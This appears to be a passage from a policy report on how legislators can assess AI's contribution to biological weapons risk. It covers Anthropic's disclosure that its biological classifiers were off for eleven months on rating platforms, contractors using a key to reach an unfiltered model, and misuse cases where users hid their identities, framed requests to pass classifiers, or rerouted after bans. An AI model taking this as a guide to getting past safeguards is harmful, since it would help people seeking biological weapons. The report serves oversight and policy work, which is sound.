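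METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a different part of the February report, on the automation of research. It published its original review, an updated version and an appendix on its methods. The updated version anticipated revisions that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. A review like this can change what a company publishes, and outsiders can follow the disagreement.

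Such reviews are not required. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, may request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but had not requested one for the August report.

### Eleven months without filters

In August Anthropic disclosed a failure that undercut its February argument. The company pays people, mostly through outside vendors, to talk to its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026 the biological classifiers did not run on any of these conversations. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging that would have flagged suspicious conversations for review.

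The vendors did the vetting, and many of them had no process that could stop even the relatively unskilled attackers in the CB-1 threat model. Anthropic concedes that someone who meant harm could probably have got a job with one of them.

To find out what had happened, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed during those months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations. They found a handful with content that could have had both peaceful and harmful uses, but no clear misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

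That is fairly reassuring, unless the search missed many dangerous conversations. Reading a random sample of the unflagged ones would help only a little. If staff read 3,000 and found nothing, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 were dangerous, but as many as 133,000 of the 133 million exchanges could still be dangerous.

Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low. It says its February assessment did not consider the rating platforms as a source of risk. The company had listed jailbreaks, stolen weights and abused exemptions, and gave reasons to discount each, while a large group of people was using its models without classifiers. SecureBio could not have found this gap even in an unredacted report, because Anthropic did not know about it. To find such a gap, a reviewer would have to inspect the company's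 systems, for example by sending harmless test prompts through every route people use to access a model.

An outsider's tip revealed a second problem in April. A few contractors had obtained a digital key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including, for about two weeks, Mythos Preview without biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it. The company has since said that the first discovery makes it more likely that other similar failures exist.

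Policymakers know more about safeguards because Anthropic published an embarrassing correction, which no outsider could have forced it to do. It would be a pity if other companies concluded that they should disclose less.

### Five cases of concerning use

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, includes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic withheld the names of people, institutions and countries, and wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm".

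The first case began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed that a military institute carry out research to make a virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access from countries Anthropic does not serve. They banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and later routed biology questions to more permissive models from other companies.

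In the second, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how a bird flu virus adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models limited this work to its weakest ones, and the company judged the help mainly clerical. In the third, a customer of another reseller used Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, to draft a whole grant application on a family of viruses in about an hour. The classifiers let it through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

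The last two cases involved venoms and toxins, and the researchers described their projects largely as searches for new medicines. One researcher asked Claude to describe the agents vaguely in official progress reports. The classifiers hardly interfered, which Anthropic says was by design because it built them to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

All five were trained scientists, several with state support, unlike the novice with modest resources in the February report's main threat model. They are closer to the groups in the threat model for novel weapons, where Anthropic's analysis was least developed. This doesn't show that novices are harmless, since scientists with long projects may simply leave more traces.

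### Detection, intent and the missing denominator

Anthropic can find misuse only in the activity it can see. The platform in the first case used a service under which Anthropic does not retain the content of conversations. By February Anthropic had also cut back on scanning conversations afterwards with slower, more powerful classifiers, because it had not found the results useful enough. It also cannot track users once they move to another company's model or to an open-weight model on a private computer.

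Intent is even harder to establish, because the same experiment can help to build a vaccine or a weapon. Concealment may not indicate harmful intent either, since all of these users had a reason to hide where they were. Anthropic does not offer its service in their countries. The company banned the accounts in the toxin cases for breaking its regional rules, so the bans are weak evidence of biological misuse. Even researchers who answer honestly might be wrong about the purpose of their work. Anthropic says that most of the thousands of scientists in the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

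Outside experts who read the account before publication differed in emphasis. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, one of them, Klein, called gain-of-function research at a military institution concerning but said nobody knew whether anyone meant to weaponise it. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist, went further than Anthropic and saw real-world evidence for the fear that bad actors were covertly seeking advanced AI.

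Intent is even harder to judge because so few users mean harm. Suppose that a million people ask a model about biology and ten of them mean harm. A filter that flags nine of those ten, and one in 1,000 of the others, will flag about 1,009 people, of whom about 1,000 are innocent. The number of flagged accounts would therefore be a very poor estimate of the number of attackers.

The five cases also cannot be used to calculate a rate, because Anthropic chose them as the most notable it had found and warned that they were not typical. The closest figure to a denominator comes from a search of 30 days of activity linked to what the company calls "adversarial state institutions", which found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That search started from institutions that already worried the company, so it cannot show how common such work is among users in general.

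A trend would be equally hard to interpret. If there were 50 concerning projects a year and Anthropic's detection rate rose from 10 to 40 per cent, the number of known cases would rise from five to 20 without any change in users' behaviour. The published number also depends on which cases the company decides to disclose. Anthropic used these cases to argue for checking users' identities and keeping their data, policies it would itself operate. A company is likely to choose cases that illustrate its argument, though the policies may be right.

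The cases do show that scientists doing risky research want these models enough to hide their identities, that the classifiers block some of that research, and that bans do not keep a determined reseller away for long. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat from help Claude has given.

### What mandatory incident reporting would add

Anthropic believes that no private company had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its products for biological weapons. If so, the public record of such use comes from one developer. A legal duty to report would add other developers' records, and the first case suggests why these matter. Anthropic saw the blocked requests, while other companies would have seen what happened to the requests sent to their models. A government office that received reports from all of them could combine this information, including names and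 technical details that nobody should publish.

A duty to report incidents would need a common definition of an incident. Developers would also have to disclose figures such as how many users they have, what share of traffic they monitor and how many accounts their staff investigated. Those figures would not reveal the true rate of misuse, but they would show whether developers had also searched more when the number of cases rose.

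Reporting should cover failures of safeguards as well as suspicious users. The existing deadlines in California and New York apply to safety incidents, and California's definition of a critical one centres on events such as actual harm or a model deceiving its developer. If a model ran for eleven months without classifiers and a later search found no clear misuse, that would probably not count. Near misses like this happen more often than disasters, so they are more useful for learning which safeguards fail.

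A law that requires companies to report misuse could discourage them from looking for it, because a company that doesn't look has nothing to report. Such a law therefore needs a minimum standard of monitoring and someone outside the company to check that it is met. Developers of open-weight models could report little beyond what they learn from public sources.

The idea has some industry support. In proposals published in June, Anthropic (2026) asked governments to require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, use external evaluators, and continuously disclose results, risks and incidents. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report increasing calls for government review of new models to replace the current voluntary consultations. Until such requirements become law, a company that publishes its failures will look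 worse than one that withholds them.

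## Hearings, expert panels and international forums

Evidence about AI and biology comes in different forms, and no formula combines them into one answer. A virology test produces a percentage, a laboratory trial produces a ratio with a wide margin of error, and a developer's misuse report describes a handful of cases. Few legislators have time to read all of it, so they use hearings, expert panels and conferences to ask people who have, and then decide whom to believe.

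Hearings, expert panels and international forums let a virologist explain to a senator why a test score means less than it seems to, and let critics object to a claim while the person making it is there to reply. They produce no new data, but they can show whether people disagree about facts or about how much risk to accept. More testing might settle only the factual disagreements. Unlike a benchmark, a panel can also make recommendations. The result depends heavily on who takes part and what they have read.

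### Hearings and forums in Congress

On 25 July 2023 a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on what principles should guide the regulation of AI. The committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023) lists three witnesses: the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. None was a biosecurity specialist, but biological weapons dominated the news coverage.

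Amodei said that making a biological weapon involves some knowledge that cannot be found on Google or in textbooks, and that AI tools could already supply part of it. According to The Star's *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023), he added that AI could not yet help anyone build such a weapon, and called the danger "medium-term". The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) quotes a more specific passage, in which he extrapolated two to three years ahead.

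His evidence came from Anthropic itself. *AI could deliver bioweapons capabilities to bad actors, safety chief warns* (Kasperowicz, 2023) reports that the company had spent six months on a study with biosecurity experts. Anthropic put the work at more than 150 hours and published only a summary, so the senators could not check the claim on which the rest of the warning depended.

The two to three years in Amodei's forecast ended in July 2026, and the forecast has been more accurate about knowledge than about attacks. By then Anthropic had concluded that one of its models had probably crossed the company's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons. But few novices succeeded in the 2025 laboratory trial even with AI, and nobody has shown that AI has enabled "many more actors" to carry out large attacks, as Amodei feared it would.

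Eshoo and Crenshaw had introduced the bill on AI and biosecurity risk assessment a week before the hearing. In September 2023 the subcommittee's two leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, proposed an independent body to license the most powerful models. Congress has enacted neither proposal.

In the autumn of 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held the AI Insight Forums, a series of nine closed-door sessions with invited guests. The eighth, on 6 December, was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023) lists a trade union official and a venture capitalist among its guests. Alexander Titus, who also sat on the national biotechnology commission, was one of the few guests with a background in biology.

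The participants did not agree on what the session was about. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, argued that people should expect to lose control of very capable AI systems, a danger that has little to do with biological weapons. Janet Haven, who directs the research institute Data & Society, told the senators that the best way to deal with theoretical future risks was to address the ways AI harms Americans now (Data & Society, 2023). Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation urged them to stay clear-eyed about "grandiose, uncertain claims". She wrote in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* that new technologies often prompt claims that humanity has acquired a power it cannot control.

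Each guest could submit up to five pages in advance, so the opening positions are public, but the discussion that followed is not. Outsiders therefore cannot see which arguments withstood rebuttal, which removes much of the benefit of bringing opponents together. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) named as common ground that AI has both good and bad uses and carries both immediate and long-term risks, which hardly anyone would have disputed before the meeting.

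The ninth forum, held the same day, covered national security. It focused on using AI to strengthen the American military, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*.

The four senators published their conclusions in May 2024 as the Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate*, which lists the eighth forum under the milder title "Safeguarding Against AI Risks". Among many other items, the roadmap supported funding for defence, energy and homeland security officials to assess and reduce AI-enhanced biological threats. It was non-binding and left the details to committees.

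The House hearing of 17 December 2025 was the first of these to focus on biology. The oversight subcommittee of the Energy and Commerce Committee asked whether existing safeguards were adequate. Jassi Pannu testified alongside Matthew McKnight, who ran the biosecurity business of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The database *Congressional Witnesses* also lists James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA, and Fiona Havers, who had led the federal tracking of hospital admissions for respiratory viruses. If these four were the whole panel, as appears to be the case, no AI company testified.

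Pannu relied on published tests, including the virology and agent benchmarks, the AI-designed phages and the study of screening software. Her audience could look up what she cited, unlike the senators in 2023. She said the risk from AI was likely to grow "in the coming years" and repeatedly said that only a narrow set of biological models was worrying.

Most of the exchanges in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* are about how to respond to the risks. Crenshaw, who had co-sponsored the 2023 assessment bill, asked about AI's benefits for biosecurity. McKnight replied that protein-design tools can also help interpret a sample by predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does. He told another member about software that scores whether someone has engineered an organism's DNA. His company worked on such software, so he was also describing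 its products. The committee's account comes from its Republican majority and quotes only Republican questioners.

Clarke (2025), a Democrat, argued instead in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* that cuts to the health department had left the country less prepared than ever for a pandemic, whether the virus was natural or made with AI. She asked how Congress could deal with future AI threats while its leaders ignored present public health crises. This is a strong point about health security, since hospitals and vaccines are useful whatever the origin of an outbreak, but it is not evidence about whether AI makes outbreaks more likely.

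Pannu asked the subcommittee to press the White House for its overdue policies on gene synthesis and dangerous research. The White House issued the research policy seven months later and the synthesis policy eleven months later. President Trump had already ordered both in May 2025, so the hearing could at most have sped them up.

A House science subcommittee returned to the subject in September 2026. Its leaders had written to the Energy Department, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation about biotechnology and security, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Babin, McCormick Seek Information on Federal Biotechnology Research and Security*. Legis1, a site that follows Congress, reports that the committee asked agencies whether they had carried out the biotechnology commission's recommendations. Committees too rarely check whether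 earlier advice was followed, and a hearing that does so can be more useful than one that gathers new recommendations.

In Britain, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee held hearings on large language models and reported in February 2024. It judged that an AI-related catastrophe with thousands of British deaths was unlikely within three years, but could not rule one out as models improved and open models spread. In the short term, it was more worried about threats such as cyber attacks and disinformation. The European Parliament dealt with biological risk mainly while negotiating the AI Act.

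### What the official panels concluded

The Department of Homeland Security completed its report for President Biden in April 2024. Its office for countering weapons of mass destruction had consulted AI developers, national laboratories and academics about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The office concluded that AI could lower barriers for attackers at every level of skill as the technology advanced. It also warned that gaps in existing biological and chemical security rules, combined with wider use of AI, could make both deliberate and accidental harm more likely, but it did not estimate how much more likely.

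A National Academies committee reviewed the scientific literature on biological AI models and assessed what they could design. Its March 2025 report found that the models could help design toxins and other single molecules and, to a limited extent, changes to existing viruses. The committee found no tool that could design a wholly new virus, and said that making and testing a design would still be difficult.

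The committee's main advice was an "if-then" strategy. If researchers collect a certain kind of dataset, officials should start watching for the ability that a model could learn from it. If that ability appears, they should watch for the next step towards a physical product. This lets assessors act before anyone can prove harm, and it allows for the fact that the committee's own findings will go out of date.

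They started to do so within six months. The AI-designed phages used a natural virus as their template, so they do not refute the committee's finding. But someone who had read "no tool can design a new virus" as a lasting fact would have had to reconsider by September 2025.

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology to study biotechnology as a whole, and some of the commission's members are sitting legislators. Its chair is Senator Todd Young, one of the four hosts of the Insight Forums. The commission treats misuse as one problem within a contest for industrial leadership, above all with China. Its *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2024), for example, pairs protection against misuse with economic competitiveness and the open exchange of information. In its final report of April 2025, the commission called biological data a strategic resource and said the government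 should collect more of it and restrict access to the most sensitive part.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Bengio, has the widest authorship, with more than 100 contributing experts. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The report reviews existing research and includes no original testing. On biological weapons, it highlights that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

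| Panel | Subject | Judgement of the risk at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security, April 2024 | AI and all weapons of mass destruction | Barriers to attack may fall as AI advances |
| National Academies, March 2025 | Biological AI models | Real help with molecules, none with wholly new viruses; laboratory work still limits attackers |
| Biotechnology commission, April 2025 | American biotechnology | Misuse justifies targeted controls; losing to China is the larger worry |
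| *International AI Safety Report*, February 2026 | General-purpose AI | Meaningful help to novices not ruled out; effect on real attacks unclear |

The apparent rise in alarm down the table is partly real, because models improved a great deal in those two years. But the four assessments addressed different questions, and their answers are compatible. The Academies examined design tools and the international report examined mostly chatbots, so it could be true both that AI cannot design a pandemic virus and that it might help someone make a known one. None of the four put a probability on an attack.

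### Roundtables, academic reports and Asilomar

Advocacy groups and universities convene their own meetings, often with officials present. In 2023 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023) brought together leading AI companies, executive branch officials and biosecurity experts to discuss what each should do next. The Federation of American Scientists organised the larger Washington roundtable of 12 June 2025 with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit best known for a 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI development. Staff from the offices of Senator Schumer and Representative Chrissy Houlahan attended, as did officials of the biotechnology commission.

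The Future of Life Institute also paid for the event and the report, and a member of its staff wrote the briefing paper on the nature of the risk. The paper called AI's help to attackers "currently marginal", citing the RAND and OpenAI planning studies, but warned that this was changing. The judgement that this help was marginal is more credible coming from an organisation known for stressing AI's dangers, though the studies had tested models from 2023.

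Participants agreed that AI was changing the risk but disagreed about how fast. Some thought that design tools would shorten the cycle of experiments for a skilled attacker. Others replied that any general claim about speed was unsafe because of unreliable data, variable experiments and tacit knowledge. The Federation of American Scientists therefore advised against overconfidence in either direction, since impressive answers may not lead to real capability and today's obstacles may not last.

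Participants found it easier to agree on defences. Most favoured several layers, including limits on models, DNA screening and disease surveillance, so that if one failed, the others could still work. The report describes weaknesses in such layers. Harmless natural microbes set off false alarms in BioWatch, a federal programme to detect biological agents in the air of American cities, and officials lost trust in it. Participants also wanted assessors to publish their main findings and share sensitive details through protected channels.

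The federation added five policy options, including a rapid programme to measure uplift, and stated that the participants had not endorsed them. People who later cite "over 50 experts" can easily leave out that caveat. The report came out in January 2026, seven months after the meeting, which is the kind of delay the participants had complained about.

NTI has tried to make such discussions ongoing. Its AIxBio Global Forum brings together AI developers, biologists, officials and biosecurity specialists from several countries. Much of its work is on managed access, in which a developer lets only approved users run a sensitive tool. NTI has also reported on a Capitol Hill discussion with Senator Young, the biotechnology commission and Diggans, and described American oversight as "fragmented and reactive".

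The 1975 Asilomar conference in California is a well-known precedent for turning a scientific meeting into policy. About 150 people, mostly biologists, met to decide how to handle recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The National Institutes of Health issued its safety guidelines the following year. Pannu says the current guidelines, which developed from those, fail to account for designs by AI.

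Scientists returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA, with AI as one of the main themes. They endorsed controls on biological data, but no guidelines followed within a year. In 1975 one agency funded most recombinant DNA research and could make compliance with guidelines a condition of its grants. Private companies and foundations now fund much of the work on AI and biology, and scientists have no comparable way to make them follow a consensus.

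The fullest recent academic study is *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall was President Biden's homeland security adviser, and she and her colleagues consulted scientists, companies, and current and former officials. They argue that AI, cheaper DNA and automated laboratories are giving new actors abilities once limited to state programmes, which strains a strategy of deterring attackers by blocking or punishing them.

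The report has 33 pages on prevention and 87 on detecting outbreaks, tracing attackers, responding and recovering. This makes it closer to a health security plan than to an assessment of AI models, and closer to Clarke's priorities than her party's objections to the hearing would suggest. Its appendix of legislative proposals makes it easier for a congressional office to use than most academic work.

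### AI summits and the Biological Weapons Convention

Governments first discussed the risk together at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern. The declaration is short and general, but at the summit Britain also announced its AI Safety Institute, and the participants commissioned the review that became the *International AI Safety Report*.

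At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to explain in published frameworks which risks they would consider intolerable and how they would test for them. Many of the developers' capability thresholds come from this commitment, although Anthropic and OpenAI already had theirs. Later summits focused more on economic opportunity. The United States and Britain declined to sign the main declaration in Paris in February 2025, and the New Delhi summit a year later dealt mainly with development and public benefit.

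The Biological Weapons Convention already covers weapons designed with AI. The 1972 treaty bans biological agents for hostile purposes "whatever their origin or method of production", so its members don't need to amend it for each new technology. But it has no inspectors and no scientific body to tell its members what a new technology can do. A working group has been negotiating over both since 2023. In December 2024 it came close to agreeing on a way to review scientific advances, but failed because any member can block a decision.

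President Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that his administration would lead work on an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, but he gave few details. Verification would mostly concern states. It would do little to stop a small group from using a chatbot to help make a biological weapon, and the convention leaves such groups to each country's criminal law.

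### The open letter of June 2026

The broadest agreement so far is about synthetic DNA. On 3 June 2026 two Washington think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), published a letter asking Congress to make synthesis screening mandatory (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). The signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the leaders of several companies that make DNA, former national security officials from both parties, and Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist known for his scepticism about AI hype.

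They wanted the requirement to cover makers of synthesis machines as well as DNA suppliers. Suppliers would also keep records, so that investigators could trace a threat ordered in pieces that each looked harmless.

The letter cites models' success against virologists on written questions, but it calls the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and bases its concern on the trend. The signatories add that the case for screening does not depend on any view of AI. Some coverage was less careful than the letter. The Decoder's headline, *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, makes a claim about novices that is not in the letter and that the laboratory trial gives little reason to believe.

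The agreement partly reflects who pays for screening. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, points out that screening costs model developers almost nothing because the burden falls on DNA suppliers. Firms with about 80 per cent of the world's capacity already screen voluntarily, and a legal requirement would stop cheaper rivals from undercutting them. These interests don't make the proposal wrong, but the signatures of AI executives are weak evidence that they would support equally firm rules for their own models.

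The letter praised existing efforts in Congress, including the bill by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar. The signatories asked for a universal rule, but the November 2026 screening policy covers only buyers with federal funding. One signatory argues in The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that without audits and penalties, even a universal rule would amount to a voluntary guideline.

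### The alarmed and the sceptical

On most points, the two camps accept the same studies but draw different conclusions about what to do.

| Point in dispute | Reasons for alarm | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| What models can do now | They outscore virologists on written tests, and developers cannot rule out serious help | Few novices finished the laboratory tasks, with or without AI |
| Where the trend leads | Scores have risen quickly since 2023, and weights cannot be recalled after release | People have made similar claims about earlier technologies; biological data may limit progress |
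| Laboratory skill | Automation and better advice will replace some of it | It has stopped most past attackers and still stops most novices |
| What deserves attention first | One successful attack could kill on a huge scale | AI already harms people, and cuts to public health weaken the response to any outbreak |

The skeptics raise two different objections. Omaar questions the predictions themselves, while Haven and Clarke mainly object to the order of priorities. Someone could accept everything Haven and Clarke say and still want an assessment, which costs very little compared with a public health budget. Those who are alarmed also have different concerns. Bourgon's argument is about loss of control and adds no evidence about biological weapons, so a legislator should not count his alarm and Amodei's as two opinions on the same question.

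The sceptics have the better evidence on current models working with novices. Their argument from past false alarms is weaker, because it would apply equally to every new technology, including any that turned out to be dangerous. Those who are alarmed have a stronger case about the trend, but rising test scores do not show when, or whether, laboratory success will follow. The letter's organisers got both camps to sign by proposing something that makes sense whichever camp is right.

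### Who was in the room

The same few dozen people appear repeatedly. Diggans was apparently a witness at the House hearing and took part in the Capitol Hill discussion. He also co-wrote the study of screening software, signed the open letter, and chairs the industry group whose members screen voluntarily. Beth Cameron, Drew Endy, David Relman and McKnight all helped with the Belfer report and signed the letter two months before the report appeared. Such overlap is normal in a small field, and these people know the subject, but readers should not treat a hearing, a report and a letter that agree as three independent judgements.

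The American discussions included few people from the universities that build and give away biological AI models, or from the companies that release open-weight chatbots, although rules on either would affect them most. Chinese experts attended some of the international meetings but none of the American ones described here. This is a serious gap because China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk. The discussions also lacked people who had tried and failed to do the laboratory work with a chatbot's help. Senators might have learned a good deal from one or two of the trial's 153 novices.

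Many conclusions also rest on the developers' own data. In 2023 Amodei supplied both the evidence and the warning. In 2025 companies announced that they could not rule out their models giving serious help to novices. The international report repeated those announcements, so officials can now cite an international panel for a claim that came from the companies. With enough repetition, a precaution by two or three companies can look like a scientific consensus. The virology score in the open letter comes from a better source, because outside groups wrote the test, but the head of SecureBio, one of those groups, signed the letter.

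Open panels can judge what models do, but intelligence agencies are far more likely to know how many people are trying to carry out biological attacks. That number matters as much as any other in an estimate of risk. Officials with security clearances can combine the two kinds of evidence, but the public then has to trust a conclusion without seeing the reasons for it, as it does with a company's redacted report. The usual compromise is a public report with a classified annex. This works best when someone independent can read the annex and say publicly whether it supports the report.

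### From recommendation to legal text

California offers the clearest example of a panel's advice becoming law. After vetoing a stricter AI safety bill in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. In June 2025, they cited test results from OpenAI and Anthropic as signs that biological risks had grown since the veto. They recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and report incidents. SB 53 was still before the legislature, and its sponsor amended it to match their recommendations.

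Some of the wording in the European Union's AI Act can be traced to an agreement between the White House and seven AI companies. In July 2023 they agreed to examine how AI could "lower barriers to entry" for making weapons. The G7 countries used nearly the same words in their code of conduct for developers that October, and the EU then put them in a recital, or explanatory paragraph, of the Act. Bengio later led one of the expert groups that drafted the code of practice under the Act. Companies helped write the original phrase, so its spread shows influence but not independent scientific advice.

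The companies' voluntary promises in Seoul had a similar effect. They gave legislators a requirement that the industry could hardly call impossible, and California and the European Union later required safety frameworks by law.

Recommendations to Congress have had less success. According to Pannu, a bill pending in December 2025 would create a "Web of Biological Data" with tiers of access, as the biotechnology commission had proposed. The commission has an advantage because some of its members can introduce its recommendations themselves. Congress has not yet acted on the proposal for an official list of capabilities of concern.

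Timing and political interest seem to matter at least as much as the quality of the advice. A workshop summary from CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes a "boom-and-bust cycle" of White House interest in biosecurity over nearly 30 years and six administrations. The advice that has reached legal texts has mostly become requirements for companies to publish, report or screen something. No legislature has adopted a panel's judgement of how large the risk is, partly because no panel has offered one in a form that could be used in a law.

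## Which bodies should assess, and what their mandate should specify

A legislature that wants a usable judgement of the risk has to assign someone to make it. No existing body can do everything the assessor would need to do: understand both biology and AI, examine models with their safeguards off, read intelligence about possible attackers, and publish findings that its own government or the AI companies might dislike.

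| Candidate | Expertise | Access to models | Classified information | Power over developers | Staff and money | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPR | Outbreaks and medical supplies | None of its own | Yes | None | Large, but not set up to test AI | Does not promote AI; answers to the health secretary |
| CAISI | Testing AI models | Voluntary agreements | Through partner agencies | None | $10–15 million in 2026 | Part of a department that promotes the industry |
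| Homeland Security | Terrorism and biological threats | None of its own | Yes | None | Large, with its own biological laboratory | Answers to the President |
| Energy Department laboratories | Biology, weapons and computing | By agreement | Yes | None | Large; can work for other agencies | Their department also promotes AI for science |
| UK AI Security Institute | Testing AI models, including in biology | Voluntary agreements | Through British agencies | None | Almost six times CAISI's funding | Outside American politics, but part of the British government |
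| EU AI Office | General-purpose models | Can compel it | Very little | Can demand information and changes, backed by fines | More than 125 staff in 2025, for all its AI work | Part of the European Commission, which also promotes AI |
| Licensed private verifiers | Varies | By law, if Congress passes the FRONTIER Act | Only with clearances | None; can refer cases to government | Fees from developers | The developer chooses and pays them |

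### Two institutes that test models

CAISI is the obvious American choice because it already tests AI models, but its budget is small. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* puts its funding at $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts about $15 million by including half of a two-year government loan. Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026) puts the figure at $11 million and reports a request to raise it to $28 million for fiscal 2027, partly for work on chemical and biological threats. By Transformer's figures, even $28 million would be about a third of the British institute's budget.

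More money would help CAISI hire, which is difficult because AI companies pay much better, but it would not give CAISI any authority. Transformer reports that neither the companies nor other federal agencies have to act on its findings. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. An assessor that cannot publish may still be useful to officials, but it does not inform Congress or the public.

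H.R. 9363 would write CAISI into law, authorise $20 million a year for it, and commission a study of whether to move it out of NIST. The House science committee advanced the bill on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, told a House hearing that CAISI probably needed closer to $100 million a year.

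CAISI also belongs to a department whose main purpose is economic growth. In its budget request, NIST justifies the expansion partly by citing America's "technological and marketplace dominance". CAISI's staff may therefore find it awkward to report that an American product is dangerous.

The UK AI Security Institute has published much more about biology than CAISI has. Transformer points out that recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported some privately. But the British institute also depends on companies' cooperation, and Congress cannot tell it what to test or when, so it would be a good source of second opinions for an American assessor but could not replace that assessor.

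### Homeland Security and the national laboratories

Homeland Security knows more than either institute about people who might attack. Its laboratory in Maryland studies biological threats, and the department already decides which agents pose a "material threat" to the country. That finding allows the health department to buy certain medical supplies in advance. Homeland Security's 2024 report on AI showed that it can gather evidence from companies and laboratories, but the Trump administration's 2026 budget proposed breaking up the office that wrote the report.

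The Energy Department's national laboratories have biologists, supercomputers and staff with security clearances on the same sites. The Los Alamos pilot showed that they can also run trials with novices. Pannu mentions a $47 million contract for Ginkgo Bioworks to build a fully automated microbiology laboratory at Pacific Northwest, one of these laboratories. Researchers there will be able to observe how much hands-on skill automation replaces.

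The Energy Department also leads a national effort to use AI in science, so it would be judging tools that it promotes. That is a reason to have its laboratories run the tests and another body draw the conclusions.

### Pannu's proposals for CAISI

Pannu's December 2025 testimony contains the most detailed published plan for giving CAISI this work. She asked Congress to authorize CAISI to define the narrow set of biological AI models that could harm society, using a list of capabilities of concern. CAISI would revisit the list at least every six months, and more often if the technology moved faster. Congress would specify enough staff and money for this in the same instruction.

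CAISI would also develop tests for the listed capabilities, and the results would determine which precautions apply. Separately, Pannu wants Congress to fund CAISI to track the benefits and risks of chatbots, AI agents and laboratory robots.

She argues that an official list would give biologists more confidence about which work is safe to pursue. It would also replace the present arrangement, in which each developer or research group decides for itself what to worry about.

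The six-month review could conflict with administrative law. American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them before they can bind anyone, which often takes more than six months. Congress could avoid this delay by letting CAISI's list trigger an assessment immediately, while leaving any restrictions on a model to a slower process. CAISI would still need biologists, and it competes for money with related work. For example, a House committee's report, summarised by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, would provide up to $6 million, equivalent to more than half of CAISI's regular funding, for NIST to develop DNA screening standards.

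### A health agency, or several agencies

The sponsors of the 2023 assessment bill chose ASPR, and there is a reasonable case for that choice. ASPR already has a legal duty to assess threats to public health with the intelligence agencies. Its staff know how outbreaks affect hospitals, and they can use an assessment's findings directly when deciding what to stockpile. It is also not responsible for promoting the AI industry. But ASPR has no standing access to models and no record of testing them, so on its own it would have to rely on what developers and other agencies told it.

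Agencies could divide the work according to the three parts of the expected-harm formula (attempts, chance of success and harm). Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies are best placed to estimate how many people might attack. CAISI and the national laboratories can study how much a model improves an attacker's chances. ASPR can estimate how much harm a successful attack would do, given the hospitals and medicines available.

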